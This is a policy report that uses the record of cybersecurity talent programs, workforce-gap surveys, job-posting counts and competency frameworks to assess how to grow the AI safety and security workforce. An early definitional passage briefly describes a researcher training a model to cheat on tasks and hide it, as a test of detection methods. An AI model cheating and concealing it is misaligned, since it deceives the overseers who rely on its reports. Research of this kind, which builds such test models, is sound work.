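# Building an AI safety and security workforce: evidence from cybersecurity talent programs

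## Cybersecurity talent programs and the AI safety workforce

Governments, universities and charities run cybersecurity talent programs to increase the number of people who can protect computer systems from attack. Some programs pay for a student's degree in return for a few years of government work, as the United States has done since 2001. Others publish lists of the jobs in the field and the skills each one needs, hold contests for teenagers, accredit university courses, or let agencies hire specialists outside the usual rules. Other countries have also built programs. In 2026 the US government added artificial intelligence (AI) to its scholarship program. The record of these programs therefore matters to people concerned about the shortage of researchers, engineers and policy specialists who work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm.

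### What these specialists do

A cybersecurity specialist protects computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. The most familiar job is the analyst who watches a network for intruders. *Cyber Defense Analyst*, a job profile from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists thirteen core tasks. The analyst receives alerts from monitoring tools, looks for the cause of each one, separates attacks from harmless anomalies, and passes serious incidents on with a record of what happened. If a tool flags a laptop that sent a large file abroad at three in the morning, the analyst has to find out whether backup software or a thief sent it. Employers use at least ten other titles for this job, including "Security Operator" and "Sensor Analyst", and CISA now lists it as Defensive Cybersecurity.

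AI safety is research, engineering and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. For example, an evaluator at a government institute might test a new model before its release to see whether it would give practical help to someone planning a biological attack.

Alignment is the part of AI safety that involves making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and checking that they do. An alignment researcher at an AI company might train a model to cheat on certain tasks and hide it, then give the model to colleagues to see whether their methods detect the cheating.

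AI security means protecting AI systems, their trained parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and their infrastructure from theft, tampering and misuse. An engineer in this field decides which staff and machines can read the parameter files, and looks for signs that someone is copying them in bulk. Of the AI jobs, this is the most similar to a network analyst's, and an experienced analyst could probably move into it with some extra study.

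The boundary between cybersecurity and AI safety is loose. In the skills framework that US agencies use for cybersecurity, CISA describes AI security as protecting AI from cyberattack, adequately containing it where people use it, and reducing the threat when the AI or its users have malicious intent. Alignment researchers would also consider containing a potentially hostile AI part of their field.

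### From a 1998 directive to CyberAICorps

The American effort goes back to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), in which President Bill Clinton gave the government five years to develop the ability to protect power grids, banks, telephone networks and other critical infrastructure from deliberate attack. Education was one of the ten tasks he set, but it called only for a program to raise awareness of security and train people in security standards. CyberCorps, a scholarship program that students repay with government work, originated with this directive, according to the *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) from the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF manages the program with the government's personnel office and the Department of Homeland Security.

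In January 2000, the White House released its *National Plan for Information Systems Protection*. Richard Clarke, the national coordinator who introduced it, called trained specialists the most urgently needed part of the defense and "the hardest to acquire". The plan proposed five specific measures: a study of the government's computing jobs, centers to train and certify existing staff, scholarships for up to 300 students a year, recruitment in high schools, and a security awareness course for all federal employees.

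Nextgov's *Congress funds future digital defenders* (2000) reported that Congress approved the full $11.2 million requested for the cybersecurity scholarships in October 2000. That December, the White House's *Scholarship for Service* (2000) projected a first intake of about 175 students, but only 31 enrolled in fall 2001. Part of the gap may be because NSF had planned to announce the winning universities in spring 2001, which left them a few months to recruit.

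The same December fact sheet included a projected federal shortage of more than 37,000 people within six years, though it is unclear from the wording whether the figure meant security specialists or computing staff in general. Either way, 300 scholarships a year would have produced at most 1,800 people in that time, under 5 percent of the shortage officials used to justify them. CyberCorps grew, but by October 2025, after twenty-four years, NSF had counted 5,341 graduates, about a seventh of the projected six-year shortage.

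While NSF paid for study, other agencies tried to agree on what the jobs were. They produced a competency framework, a published list of the jobs in a field with the tasks, knowledge and skills each one needs. An NSF report to Congress on AI scholarships dates this framework to 2010. According to *NICE Framework History*, from the US standards agency NIST, the Department of Homeland Security wrote a first baseline of knowledge for security staff in 2007, and a council of federal technology chiefs posted the first version of the framework in September 2012. NICE, the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education, took it over. Its drafters hoped to define professional requirements much as medicine and law had done, according to NIST's *NICE Issues Cybersecurity Workforce Framework for Public Comment*. In 2015 Congress told federal agencies to label their positions with the framework's codes,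 and in 2017 NIST added work roles, which are job types defined by tasks rather than titles. NIST's *NICE Framework Change Logs* list an update to the AI security skills in December 2025 and a new version of the whole framework in April 2026.

Over these years, the emphasis also shifted from the route through school and university toward retraining adults who already have jobs, according to Rodney Petersen's (2025) *A NICE Retrospective on Shaping Cybersecurity's Future*, which looks back on his eleven years as director of NICE.

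The UK government's *Inspiring and equipping future talent* (2024) describes how officials set up CyberFirst in 2015 as a scholarship to bring students into GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Students receive £4,000 a year for a degree in any subject, plus summer training and paid placements. The organizers later added courses, school awards and a girls' competition to draw younger pupils toward the scholarship. Ministers also invested up to £2.5 million in the UK Cyber Security Council, a professional body that the government's *New strategy sets ambitions for a cyber security workforce fit for the future* presented as a way to give young people a clear career path.

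For example, the vocabulary has spread to Saudi Arabia, where the statistics office, GASTAT, includes a cybersecurity defense analyst in its official classification of jobs. The tasks listed in GASTAT's *Cybersecurity Defense Analyst* (2024) match the American profile almost phrase for phrase, which suggests a common source. British organizations also planned to run CyberFirst under license in Saudi Arabia and Canada from mid-2026, according to *TechFirst* (2025), guidance from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

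Britain and the United States have both extended these programs to AI. The British government folded CyberFirst into a wider technology program, TechFirst, whose budget NCSC's *CyberFirst overview* gives as £187 million. TechFirst includes a scholarship for master's students in AI at nine universities, and applications for the first cohort opened in January 2026. In the United States, a 2022 law required NSF to study whether an AI version of CyberCorps was needed and feasible. NSF concluded that it was, and in February 2026 it reopened CyberCorps to universities under the name CyberAICorps. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the first awards under that name went to 14 universities.

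It is less clear how much of this reaches AI safety. NSF's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, defines "CyberAI" as the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security and resilience of AI systems. Students take at least four courses in one of these two subjects and two in the other. This trains them in AI security, but the definition does not include alignment, although NSF had listed experts in "AI oversight and safety" among the people the government would need to hire. Graduates might still be able to take jobs in AI oversight and safety, since the rules accept work in the AI mission of a government organization.

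### The five stages and the narrowest one

Every program described so far acts on some part of the same sequence. People become interested in the field, those with aptitude are selected, and they then study, find a first job, and either stay or leave. The American planners of 2000 worked on several stages at once, with high school recruitment to build interest, scholarships that funded study and came with a job, and training centers for people already in government.

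An invented example shows why it matters which stage a funder picks. Suppose that each year 600 students would like to enter a field, selectors judge 200 of them suitable, universities have 50 funded seats, and employers have 40 openings for beginners. Three in four of those hired are still in the field three years later. The yearly yield is then

people retained = retention rate × the smallest of (interested, suitable, seats, openings)

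which gives 0.75 × 40 = 30. Suppose also that each seat costs $60,000.

| Change | Trained | Hired | Still there after three years | Study cost per person retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 30 | $100,000 |
| Twice as many seats | 100 | 40 | 30 | $200,000 |
| Eight more openings | 50 | 48 | 36 | about $83,000 |
| Retention rises from 75% to 90% | 50 | 40 | 36 | about $83,000 |

Doubling the seats doubles the cost but adds no one to the workforce, because the number of graduates without an opening rises from 10 to 60. A funder who counted only graduates would wrongly count this as a success. Adding eight openings instead would increase the workforce, though the table leaves out the new salaries. Beyond ten more openings, there would be too few seats to fill them.

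The arithmetic leaves out some important effects. With 100 graduates for 40 openings, employers can pick the best 40, so extra training seats may raise the quality of hires even when they don't increase the number. Some of the surplus graduates might found organizations. The stages also affect each other over time. People who stay become the supervisors of later recruits, so retention in earlier years partly determines a field's absorption capacity, meaning the number of newcomers that employers have the money, posts and supervisors to take on. Retention can also reduce hiring, since if the 40 openings exist only because 40 people left, keeping those people would have meant no openings.

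Programs rarely publish figures for every stage, but CyberFirst comes close. The UK government reported 1,800 applications for 100 scholarship places in one year, and more summer placements than students to fill them, which suggests that the number of funded places was the main constraint. Summer placements are slightly weaker evidence of employer demand than permanent posts because they cost employers much less, but 642 of the scheme's first 736 graduates went on to work in cybersecurity. American AI education may have a different constraint, since the universities that NSF consulted named hiring and keeping teaching staff as their main obstacle to growth. More scholarships would do little to fix that, at least in the short run.

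A program that funds one stage can easily miss a bottleneck at the next. *Establishing a Cyber Workforce Action Plan*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, makes a related criticism that American cybersecurity programs often operate in isolation. It proposes one coordinated path from high school to advanced careers, but there are no results from this approach yet.

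### Why cybersecurity is a natural comparison

Within living memory, cybersecurity was about as unsettled as AI safety is now. White House planners blamed the worker shortage of 2000 on too few university programs in information security, and few degrees today are devoted to alignment. Both fields grew out of computer science and draw people whom many other employers want.

AI safety and cybersecurity also share an economic problem. When a company secures its network or tests a model carefully, much of the benefit goes to customers and strangers who pay nothing for it, so companies left to themselves will probably train too few people for the work. This is the usual argument for public or charitable funding. Programs funded this way then have to compete with industry salaries, and NSF found that most AI graduates take jobs in the private sector. Most CyberFirst graduates did the same, though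 the scheme began as a way to staff government agencies.

Some institutions already act as if the comparison holds. The NSF study concluded that an AI scholarship had strong potential because it could build on proven strategies from CyberCorps. NSF runs CyberCorps, so this judgment deserves somewhat less weight. On a smaller scale, an opportunities board for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, lists the British scheme (*Student Bursary Scheme, CyberFirst*) under both information security and AI safety.

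Lessons from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI safety, for several reasons. AI safety employs far fewer people, so one large cohort of graduates could outnumber the available jobs. Its jobs are also less clearly defined, and a list of tasks for alignment researchers might be out of date soon after publication. A computer can check the answers in a security contest, but much alignment work begins with a question on which experts disagree. Many network analysts start with a bachelor's degree or less, while alignment research often requires close supervision by one of a small number of experienced people. Nearly every large organization needs someone to defend its network, but a few AI companies, institutes and charities employ most alignment researchers, so requiring graduates to work for the government could steer them away from the places where most of the research happens. These differences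 matter most for alignment and least for AI security, where the daily work, employers' needs and official job descriptions already overlap with those of cybersecurity.

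## Estimating the shortage

To find the bottleneck in a talent program, a funder needs to know how many people employers would hire. The usual measure of a shortage is the workforce gap, the estimated difference between the number of specialists organizations say they need and the number employed. The best-known estimate for cybersecurity comes from ISC2, a nonprofit association that certifies security professionals. ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) reports a worldwide gap of 4,763,963 people and a workforce of 5,468,173. In 2025, ISC2 surveyed more people than in any previous year but did not publish a gap estimate.

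### How ISC2 arrived at 4.8 million

In April and May 2024, ISC2 and the research firm Forrester surveyed 15,852 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces. ISC2 then applied a simple formula:

gap = (staff wanted over the next 12 months − current staff) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

Suppose organizations in a small country have 600 security staff and want 1,000. Over the coming year, 80 people will enter the field and 30 will leave, so the gap is (1,000 − 600) − (80 − 30) = 350. Of the four inputs, only the number of current staff could come from records, and ISC2 had to estimate even that because no one keeps a global register of security workers.

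ISC2 made its US estimate first, combining survey data on how many security staff organizations employ with official counts of US businesses of each size. It also used government figures for security analysts and trends from its own earlier studies. It then used the US estimate as the baseline for other countries, so any error in it affects their estimates too. Most of those countries had no reliable outside figure to check against.

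The method is probably most sensitive to small firms, because there are so many of them. Only about 9 percent of respondents, roughly 1,400 people worldwide, worked at organizations with fewer than 50 employees. If a country has five million firms of that size and the survey overstates the number of workers they want by one per fifty firms, the estimated gap grows by 100,000.

ISC2 included China and India in its estimate of the gap but left them out of its workforce estimate for lack of reliable data. *Mind the Gaps*, an article about the study in the trade magazine *Security Management*, gives the result as 10.2 million workers needed and 5.5 million employed. The 10.2 million is the gap plus the workforce estimate, so it includes the workers that China and India lack but not the ones they already have.

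### Stated need without a salary attached

ISC2's estimate of the cybersecurity workforce gap grew by 19.1 percent from 2023 to 2024, while the workforce grew by 0.1 percent. In the 2024 survey, 25 percent of respondents reported layoffs in their security departments and 37 percent reported budget cuts. The gap can grow despite layoffs and hiring freezes because ISC2 assumes that an organization needs the same number of people whether or not it can pay them. ISC2 warns that the gap is not an estimate of job openings.

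Respondents in 2024 named lack of budget as the main cause of shortages, whereas those in 2023 had named difficulty finding people. A new course may help an employer who can't find a qualified analyst, but not one who lacks the budget to hire.

Survey respondents also have little reason to limit the number of staff they say they need. They don't pay for the extra staff, a quarter of them have no influence over hiring, and an overworked manager will probably ask for help. But security staff may see risks that a finance department ignores, and companies probably underspend on protection that mostly benefits others. Stated need is therefore some evidence that organizations should spend more on security, but it poorly predicts how many graduates will find work.

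ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) reports the next survey, which 16,029 professionals answered in July and August 2025. ISC2 left out the workforce gap because respondents in 2024 and 2025 ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. In a separate summary, ISC2 (2025) described the old gap as the "perceived number of additional people needed". The share of respondents with critical or significant skills needs rose from 44 to 59 percent, and the share who thought they had the right number of staff rose from 30 to 34 percent.

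This was more a change of emphasis than a finding that the shortage had ended. Respondents still reported understaffed teams, and nothing in the explanation suggests that the old formula had stopped working. The reasoning has some merit, since a team that needs someone who understands cloud systems gains little from ten more network analysts. It is also convenient for ISC2, which offers certifications, a business that a shortage of skills suits at least as well as a shortage of people.

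The 2025 answers about causes are more useful to a funder than the missing headline estimate. When asked why their teams lacked skills, 30 percent of respondents said they couldn't find people who had them, 29 percent said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10 percent said they could find the right people but couldn't afford them. More training could help only the first group, because the other two lacked money.

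ISC2 does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, though the 2025 edition also came out in December. *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), a smaller ISC2 survey of 856 people, covers how jobs are changing, not headcount. In it, 62 percent of respondents did not think AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, and 26 percent thought it had.

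### Counting advertised jobs

Job postings are closer to funded demand, because an employer who advertises a job has usually budgeted a salary for it. CyberSN, a US staffing and workforce data firm, takes listings from a job data provider, removes duplicates, and sorts them by the work they describe. The counts for the first nine months of each year come from CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026).

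| January to September | US cybersecurity postings | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 | |
| 2024 | 244,911 | −10.5% |
| 2025 | 320,210 | +30.7% |
| 2026 | 235,786 | −26.4% |

Zorz (2026) points out in *The cyber talent shortage?* that the 2026 fall in job postings is less dramatic than it looks, because 2025 was unusually strong and the 2026 total is only about 4 percent below 2024's. Coker (2026) reports in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* that CyberSN could not tell whether employers now want fewer people or the market had returned to normal. Postings in the three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5 percent of one another, which suggests that demand has stabilized.

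The survey and the job postings diverged most clearly in 2024, when ISC2's global gap grew by 19 percent while CyberSN's full-year count of US postings fell from 353,368 to 338,138. Geography explains some of the difference, since the gap grew most in Asia-Pacific and Europe. But the fall in US postings is also consistent with ISC2's finding that the North American workforce shrank by 2.7 percent. A university that had expanded its courses because of the 2024 gap would have sent its first students into a smaller job market.

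Postings are an imperfect measure too, because an employer may advertise a job and never fill it, or fill it without advertising. The total also varies widely by source. Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) reports 663,434 postings in the twelve months before June 2023, as counted by CyberSeek, a joint project of NIST's NICE program, the labor data company Lightcast, and the technology trade association CompTIA. That is nearly twice CyberSN's total for the calendar year 2023, though the periods only partly overlap and CyberSeek may include more jobs in which security is one duty among several.

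CyberSeek also divides the supply of workers by the demand for them. This ratio was 69 percent in 2023, implying a US shortfall of 466,225 people, and 74 percent in June 2025 (CyberSeek, 2025). So even an estimate based on job advertisements can produce a very large gap, depending on what the analyst counts as supply.

### A much smaller gap in Britain

The UK government publishes an annual estimate. Its *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimated a workforce of about 143,000 and a gap of 3,800, or under 3 percent of the workforce. ISC2's global gap was much larger, at 87 percent of its workforce estimate. The treatment of China and India inflates that percentage, but it can hardly explain the whole difference.

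The size of an estimated shortage probably depends mostly on how the shortage is defined. The UK government's *Visual summary of key findings from the cyber security labour market survey* (2025) compares the number of people the workforce needs with the number entering it. Over four reports, the estimated gap went from 14,100 to 11,100, 3,500 and then 3,800. The summary attributes the decline to a growing supply of skills and slowing demand. About 6,000 cybersecurity graduates now enter the British labor market each year, after growth of roughly 20 percent in one academic year. Three more years of such growth would add about 4,400 entrants a year, which would more than close the gap if demand stayed the same. A British funder who believed these figures would be cautious about paying for many more general cybersecurity degrees.

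The 2026 edition, published on September 29, included an Ipsos survey of 982 businesses. *Nine basic security tasks* (Heaton, 2026) reported that 57 percent of businesses lacked confidence in their ability to do at least one of nine basic tasks, such as setting up a firewall or removing malware, up from 49 percent the year before. Among large businesses the figure was 24 percent. The skills shortage is real, but it is mostly in small firms, few of which would hire a specialist to fix it. An outside IT provider or a short course for the office manager would be a more plausible remedy.

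The supply of students is shrinking in the United States, where undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programs lost 18 percent of their students and graduate programs lost 27 percent. Press coverage links the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but enrollment figures alone can't establish the cause.

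The gap formula includes people entering the field, so a fall in enrollment will widen the gap several years later if demand holds up. An undergraduate who chose another subject in 2026 would have graduated around 2030. For alignment research, which often requires graduate study, the drop in graduate enrollment is more worrying than the undergraduate drop. But if fewer students are choosing computer science because they doubt they will find work, scholarships that lead to a job may be easier to fill.

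### How many people work on AI safety

Estimates for AI safety mostly start with a count of people already in the field. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy. He compiled a list of organizations, estimated how many people at each one worked on AI safety, and added these up. His earlier estimate for 2022 was about 400 people in total, which implies growth of roughly 40 percent a year, though some of that may reflect a more complete list.

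A count based on organizations can easily miss independent researchers and academics who study a relevant problem without calling it AI safety. Staff at large AI companies are even harder to count, because someone has to decide which of them qualify. An engineer who trains a commercial model to follow instructions is arguably doing alignment but may not be on a safety team, and staff who protect a model's parameters may be listed as ordinary security staff. Under a broad definition, the true figure could be well above 1,100.

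Even if McAleese's count of the AI safety field were three times as high, the field would be smaller than Britain's cybersecurity workforce gap. Overestimating demand by 500 people would hardly matter in a cybersecurity workforce of millions, but 500 is nearly half of McAleese's count.

A headcount also measures only the number of people employed, which is one of the inputs to a gap. Estimating the gap would require asking organizations how many people they would like and how many will leave, and their answers would have the same weaknesses as those in the ISC2 survey. An AI safety organization that depends on donations might also give a large number partly to persuade donors.

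### Advertisements for AI security

Better job counts exist for AI security. Zorz reports that US employers posted about 2,400 advertisements for AI security engineers between January and September 2026. Coker puts the increase over the same months of 2025 at 268.3 percent, which implies about 650 advertisements in the earlier period. The 2026 total is about 1 percent of cybersecurity postings, but more than twice the number of people McAleese counted in all of AI safety.

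This comparison has limits. A bank may advertise for an AI security engineer to stop customers from tricking its chatbot, and a company that trains the most powerful models may advertise for one to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. The total does not separate these jobs, although the second matters far more to AI safety.

Counts of "AI skills" are even less reliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* reported that 28.5 percent of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2 percent a year earlier. CyberSN found almost no change in the United States, where 14.6 percent of postings mentioned AI or machine learning in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 15.1 percent in the same months of 2025. The analysts used different countries, months and data, and probably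 different search terms, so a funder could find support for either rapid growth or almost none.

Many of the AI skills that security employers want have little to do with securing AI. ISC2's 2025 survey found that AI was the skill teams most often lacked, named by 41 percent. When asked which AI skills security professionals need, 42 percent chose using AI to detect and respond to threats, and 35 percent chose defending AI models from attack. A program that taught people to use AI for threat detection and response could therefore help meet employers' demand for AI skills while adding little to AI security.

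ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, also told Poireault (2026), in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, that hiring needs where AI and cybersecurity meet are uncertain, including how AI will affect demand for security staff. ISC2 has formed a coalition of employers, standards bodies and officials that plans to produce hiring guides by spring 2027.

### Projecting government demand

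Scholarships tied to government service need a hiring forecast, because a student who starts a two-year degree today will look for a job two years from now. In its study of an AI scholarship, NSF projected federal AI hires in 2028 under two growth scenarios. Using more than one makes sense because differences in the growth rate compound. An agency that hires 1,000 people this year will hire about 1,460 four years from now if hiring grows by 10 percent a year, and about 2,860 if it grows by 30 percent.

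Demand can also fall outside the range. US cybersecurity postings rose by 31 percent between 2024 and 2025. Another rise of that size would have meant about 419,000 postings in the first nine months of 2026, but employers posted 235,786. Federal hiring may be even harder to predict than private hiring because it depends on budgets and political decisions. A program can reduce this risk somewhat by setting its intake one year at a time and letting graduates work for a wide range of public employers.

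### Choosing a program from each estimate

The estimated shortage depends heavily on what is counted, as a hypothetical example shows. If the AI safety field has 1,100 people, McAleese's figure, and organizations would like to add 87 percent to their staff, as in ISC2's global estimate for cybersecurity, the stated need is about 960 people. If organizations have money for 200 vacancies this year, an invented figure, and 9.5 percent of those are entry level, the share CyberSN found in US cybersecurity postings, 19 vacancies are open to newcomers. The two cybersecurity ratios may not hold for AI safety.

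A degree again costs the funder $60,000, and a short course that prepares an experienced engineer or scientist for AI safety work costs $20,000.

| Estimate the funder uses | People | What the funder pays for | Cost | Hired this year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated need | 960 | Degrees for 960 newcomers | $57.6 million | 19 |
| Funded vacancies | 200 | Short courses for 181 experienced people | $3.6 million | 181 |
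| Vacancies open to newcomers | 19 | Degrees for 19 newcomers | $1.1 million | 19 |

The funder who relies on stated need spends about $3 million for each person hired and leaves 941 graduates without a job in the field. The short courses look far better, but they work only if enough experienced people want to switch, and each person who switches leaves a job somewhere else. Funding the 19 degrees wastes little money but barely changes the size of the field. The program adds even less if some of the 19 jobs would have gone to people who had paid for their own training, as is probably the case.

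None of these programs covers the other 760 people whom organizations would like to hire but can't afford. Employing them would cost $114 million a year if each cost $150,000. A funder who thinks the stated need is genuine should therefore consider paying for jobs, and for senior people to supervise the new hires, before paying for degrees.

The share of vacancies open to newcomers has the largest effect on the number of degrees worth funding. If it were 40 percent instead of 9.5, there would be 80 such vacancies and four times as many degrees would be worth funding, but stated need would still be 960. In cybersecurity the share also varies by type of work. CyberSN classed 24.1 percent of postings in governance, risk and compliance as entry level, against 7.3 percent in defense. The share could easily differ as much between AI policy and alignment research.

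A funder can get better numbers than these by asking employers how many people they would like to add, how many salaries they have approved for the next twelve months, and how many of those posts they would give to someone without experience. The field has about 1,100 people, so one person could put these questions to most of the large employers in a few weeks. The answers will be comparable only if employers mean the same job by the same title, and in AI security they often don't. Beale told Poireault that a bank still describes these jobs very differently from a hospital.

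## Defining the jobs and the skills they need

Cybersecurity employers used different words to describe the same jobs long before AI security existed. The main American response was the NICE Framework, a competency framework that NIST maintains.

### Tasks, knowledge and skills

The framework consists of short statements. A task statement describes something a worker does, such as developing a policy on supply chain risk. A knowledge statement describes what the worker must understand, and a skill statement describes what the worker must be able to do, such as judging whether a supplier is trustworthy. The April 2026 version contains 962 task, 693 knowledge and 556 skill statements, according to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026).

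NIST groups these statements into work roles, which don't correspond one-to-one with jobs. One person at a small company may fill four roles, and a large bank may employ thirty people in one. There were 41 roles in March 2025 (NIST, 2025), and the April 2026 release added one for people who manage security risks in supply chains.

The framework also has eleven competency areas. Each one groups the knowledge and skills for a single subject, such as cryptography, and contains no tasks, because it describes what a learner can do rather than a job. For example, a lawyer who negotiates contracts for AI software might study the AI security area without ever holding a security role.

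Roles share statements, so rewording a statement changes every role that uses it. NIST revised the cybercrime investigation role with the FBI in December 2025, adding nine statements, rewording eleven and dropping nine. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) explains that the new wording applies wherever else those eleven appear. NIST also removes duplicate and vague statements. For example, it deleted "Skill in implementing countermeasures" and "Skill in allocating resources" as too broad.

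NIST seeks public comment on new roles before releasing them. Its *Proposed NICE Framework Component Updates For Public Comment* covered three roles, for supply chain risk, general risk management and learning programs, but only the supply chain role appeared in the April 2026 version of the framework.

NIST used to revise its lists of roles and tasks much less often. According to its *Change Logs*, the lists published in August 2017 stayed in force until March 2024, because a 2020 revision changed the framework's structure but not the lists. NIST then issued four versions in just over two years. One of them removed the roles for attacking and spying on an adversary's systems, which the Defense Department keeps in its own framework.

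### The Defense Department's framework

The Defense Department (DoD) built its framework on an early version of NICE and an older set of military training standards, according to the DoD chief information officer's *Cyber Workforce Framework*. Its seven parts go beyond security to include intelligence, software engineering, and supporting jobs such as instructors and lawyers. In 2023 the department added AI roles, including specialists in machine learning, test and evaluation, and AI risk and ethics. Each role has a three-digit code. The framework had 72 roles in February 2024 (DoD 2024) and 79 by November 2026.

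Civilian agencies use work role codes mainly to count staff, but at the Defense Department the code also determines what the person in the job has to prove. DoD (2023), a manual on qualifications, identifies the department's cyber workforce by work role and sets the procedures for qualifying each person. A new employee first meets a basic requirement, usually through a degree, a training course or a certificate, and then shows a supervisor on the job that they can do the work. Slides from AFCEA (2026), a military communications association, show that the department's branches had to report both stages for cybersecurity roles in 2026, but only the first for IT and supporting roles.

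### From a role to a job advertisement

The AI risk and ethics specialist is one of the Defense Department roles closest to AI safety. According to DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*, people in this role assess the technical and societal risks of AI, from purchase or design through use, and educate those who develop it. For example, a military hospital might hire one when buying software that reads chest X-rays.

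The hiring manager starts from the role's core entries, which the department considers important for doing the job. Additional entries are optional, and DoD (2025) tells managers to ask whether each one is relevant to the position. The manager then has to turn these general statements into duties and requirements. The left column below paraphrases four core entries, and the right column is invented.

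| Core entry | Line in the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Review the security of an AI system's design, find gaps and plan how to manage them | Before purchase, identify how someone could tamper with the X-ray software's images or results |
| Develop ways to measure risk continuously | Each month, compare the software's readings with a radiologist's and report any loss of accuracy |
| Know how to assess and reduce risk | Has carried out a risk assessment of a medical device or similar system |
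| Know computer networks and network security | Understands how hospital systems exchange data |

The framework provides a starting list and a common label. The manager adds the code, the salary and the qualification the code requires, as well as the details of the job (the X-rays, the radiologist and the monthly schedule) and any standard for good work. Starting from the same entries, one hospital could hire a statistician and another a network auditor.

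The fourth entry could also exclude good candidates. Someone who has spent ten years measuring errors in medical software may know little about networks. A manager who copies the core list into the advertisement will probably lose that applicant, even though their experience suits them to the monthly accuracy check, the duty that matters most to patients.

### What happened when agencies applied the codes

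The US government has tested the NICE Framework on a large scale, because the 2015 law required agencies to code their positions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the results in *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2019). It found that 22 of 24 agencies had assigned a "not IT" code to 15,779 positions in the government's IT management job series, about 19 percent of the total. GAO also compared the codes on 120 randomly chosen IT positions at six agencies with their written descriptions, and 63 didn't match. Six of the 24 agencies had not finished coding their vacant positions, which are the ones a training program most needs to know about.

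By March 2026, seven years after the audit, the agencies had carried out all 28 of GAO's recommendations on coding. But GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) found that the Department of Homeland Security still had 688 IT managers coded as doing no IT or security work, although GAO had accepted in fiscal year 2021 that the department had coded most of these positions properly. Homeland Security officials told the auditors that only the government's personnel office, OPM, could decide whether a code was correct. OPM officials said that agencies were responsible for that, and that OPM's system checks only that codes are complete, not that they are correct.

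Agencies also differed on how much IT or security work an employee had to do to be counted. The Environmental Protection Agency coded anyone who spent at least 10 percent of their time on it, while the State Department used 25 percent. Of the 23 agencies in the audit, 17 had no defined threshold.

The resulting totals are hard to use. The agencies reported 4,151 contractors at a cost of $5.2 billion, or about $1.26 million each. That average is so high because 22 of the 23 agencies had only partial data on contractors or none. Their count of 63,934 federal employees is better, but GAO also considers it incomplete and unreliable.

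OPM built a dashboard in 2023 so that agencies could compare their cyber workforces. *Cyber Workforce* (GAO, 2026) found that five of the six agencies it examined did not use it. The dashboard shows percentages instead of headcounts, for security reasons, and State Department officials complained that it left out their foreign service staff. Most of the six agencies relied on their own systems.

The frameworks have been more successful as a vocabulary. NIST links its work roles to industry certificates and to the occupation codes that US labor statisticians use, so a researcher can connect job advertisements, certificates and wage surveys. Course designers use the statements too. For example, *AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser-based course for pupils aged about 11 to 14 whose lessons match NICE codes. The American job descriptions have also spread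 to Saudi Arabia, which is further evidence that other governments find them useful.

There is much less evidence that this vocabulary has improved hiring or security. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2023) examined how NIST assesses the NICE program and recommended that NIST use objective data to measure progress. NIST's parent department agreed with its eight recommendations, but none had been implemented by March 2026. A funder can therefore cite the NICE Framework as a widely used model, but not as one with a measured effect on the shortage.

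### Certificates as a requirement

Employers that agree on a list of skills may want to require a certificate that covers them. In 2005, the Defense Department began requiring security staff to earn certificates approved for their job category. In February 2023, it replaced those rules with the current manual, which emphasizes demonstrated ability and allows several ways to qualify, according to DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Development*.

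Mark Gorak, the official who oversees this work, told GovCIO Media & Research (*DOD Shifts Cyber Workforce Strategy to Prioritize Skills Over Pedigree*) that he cares more about whether people can do the job than about their pedigree. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he was describing a practical test. The department would put candidates into a cyber range, a simulated network for practice, and test them on everything the role requires, with a time limit so strict that they would need AI to finish. Gorak was describing what a large employer now prefers, not comparing how certified and uncertified staff perform.

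A certificate can still be useful to an employer who can't easily test applicants. Suppose 100 people apply for junior jobs and 40 of them could do the work. If 30 applicants hold a certificate and 20 of those could do the work, requiring the certificate raises the share of capable applicants from 40 to 67 percent but rejects half of the capable people. An employer with 100 applicants for two jobs may accept that loss, but a field that is short of people probably shouldn't.

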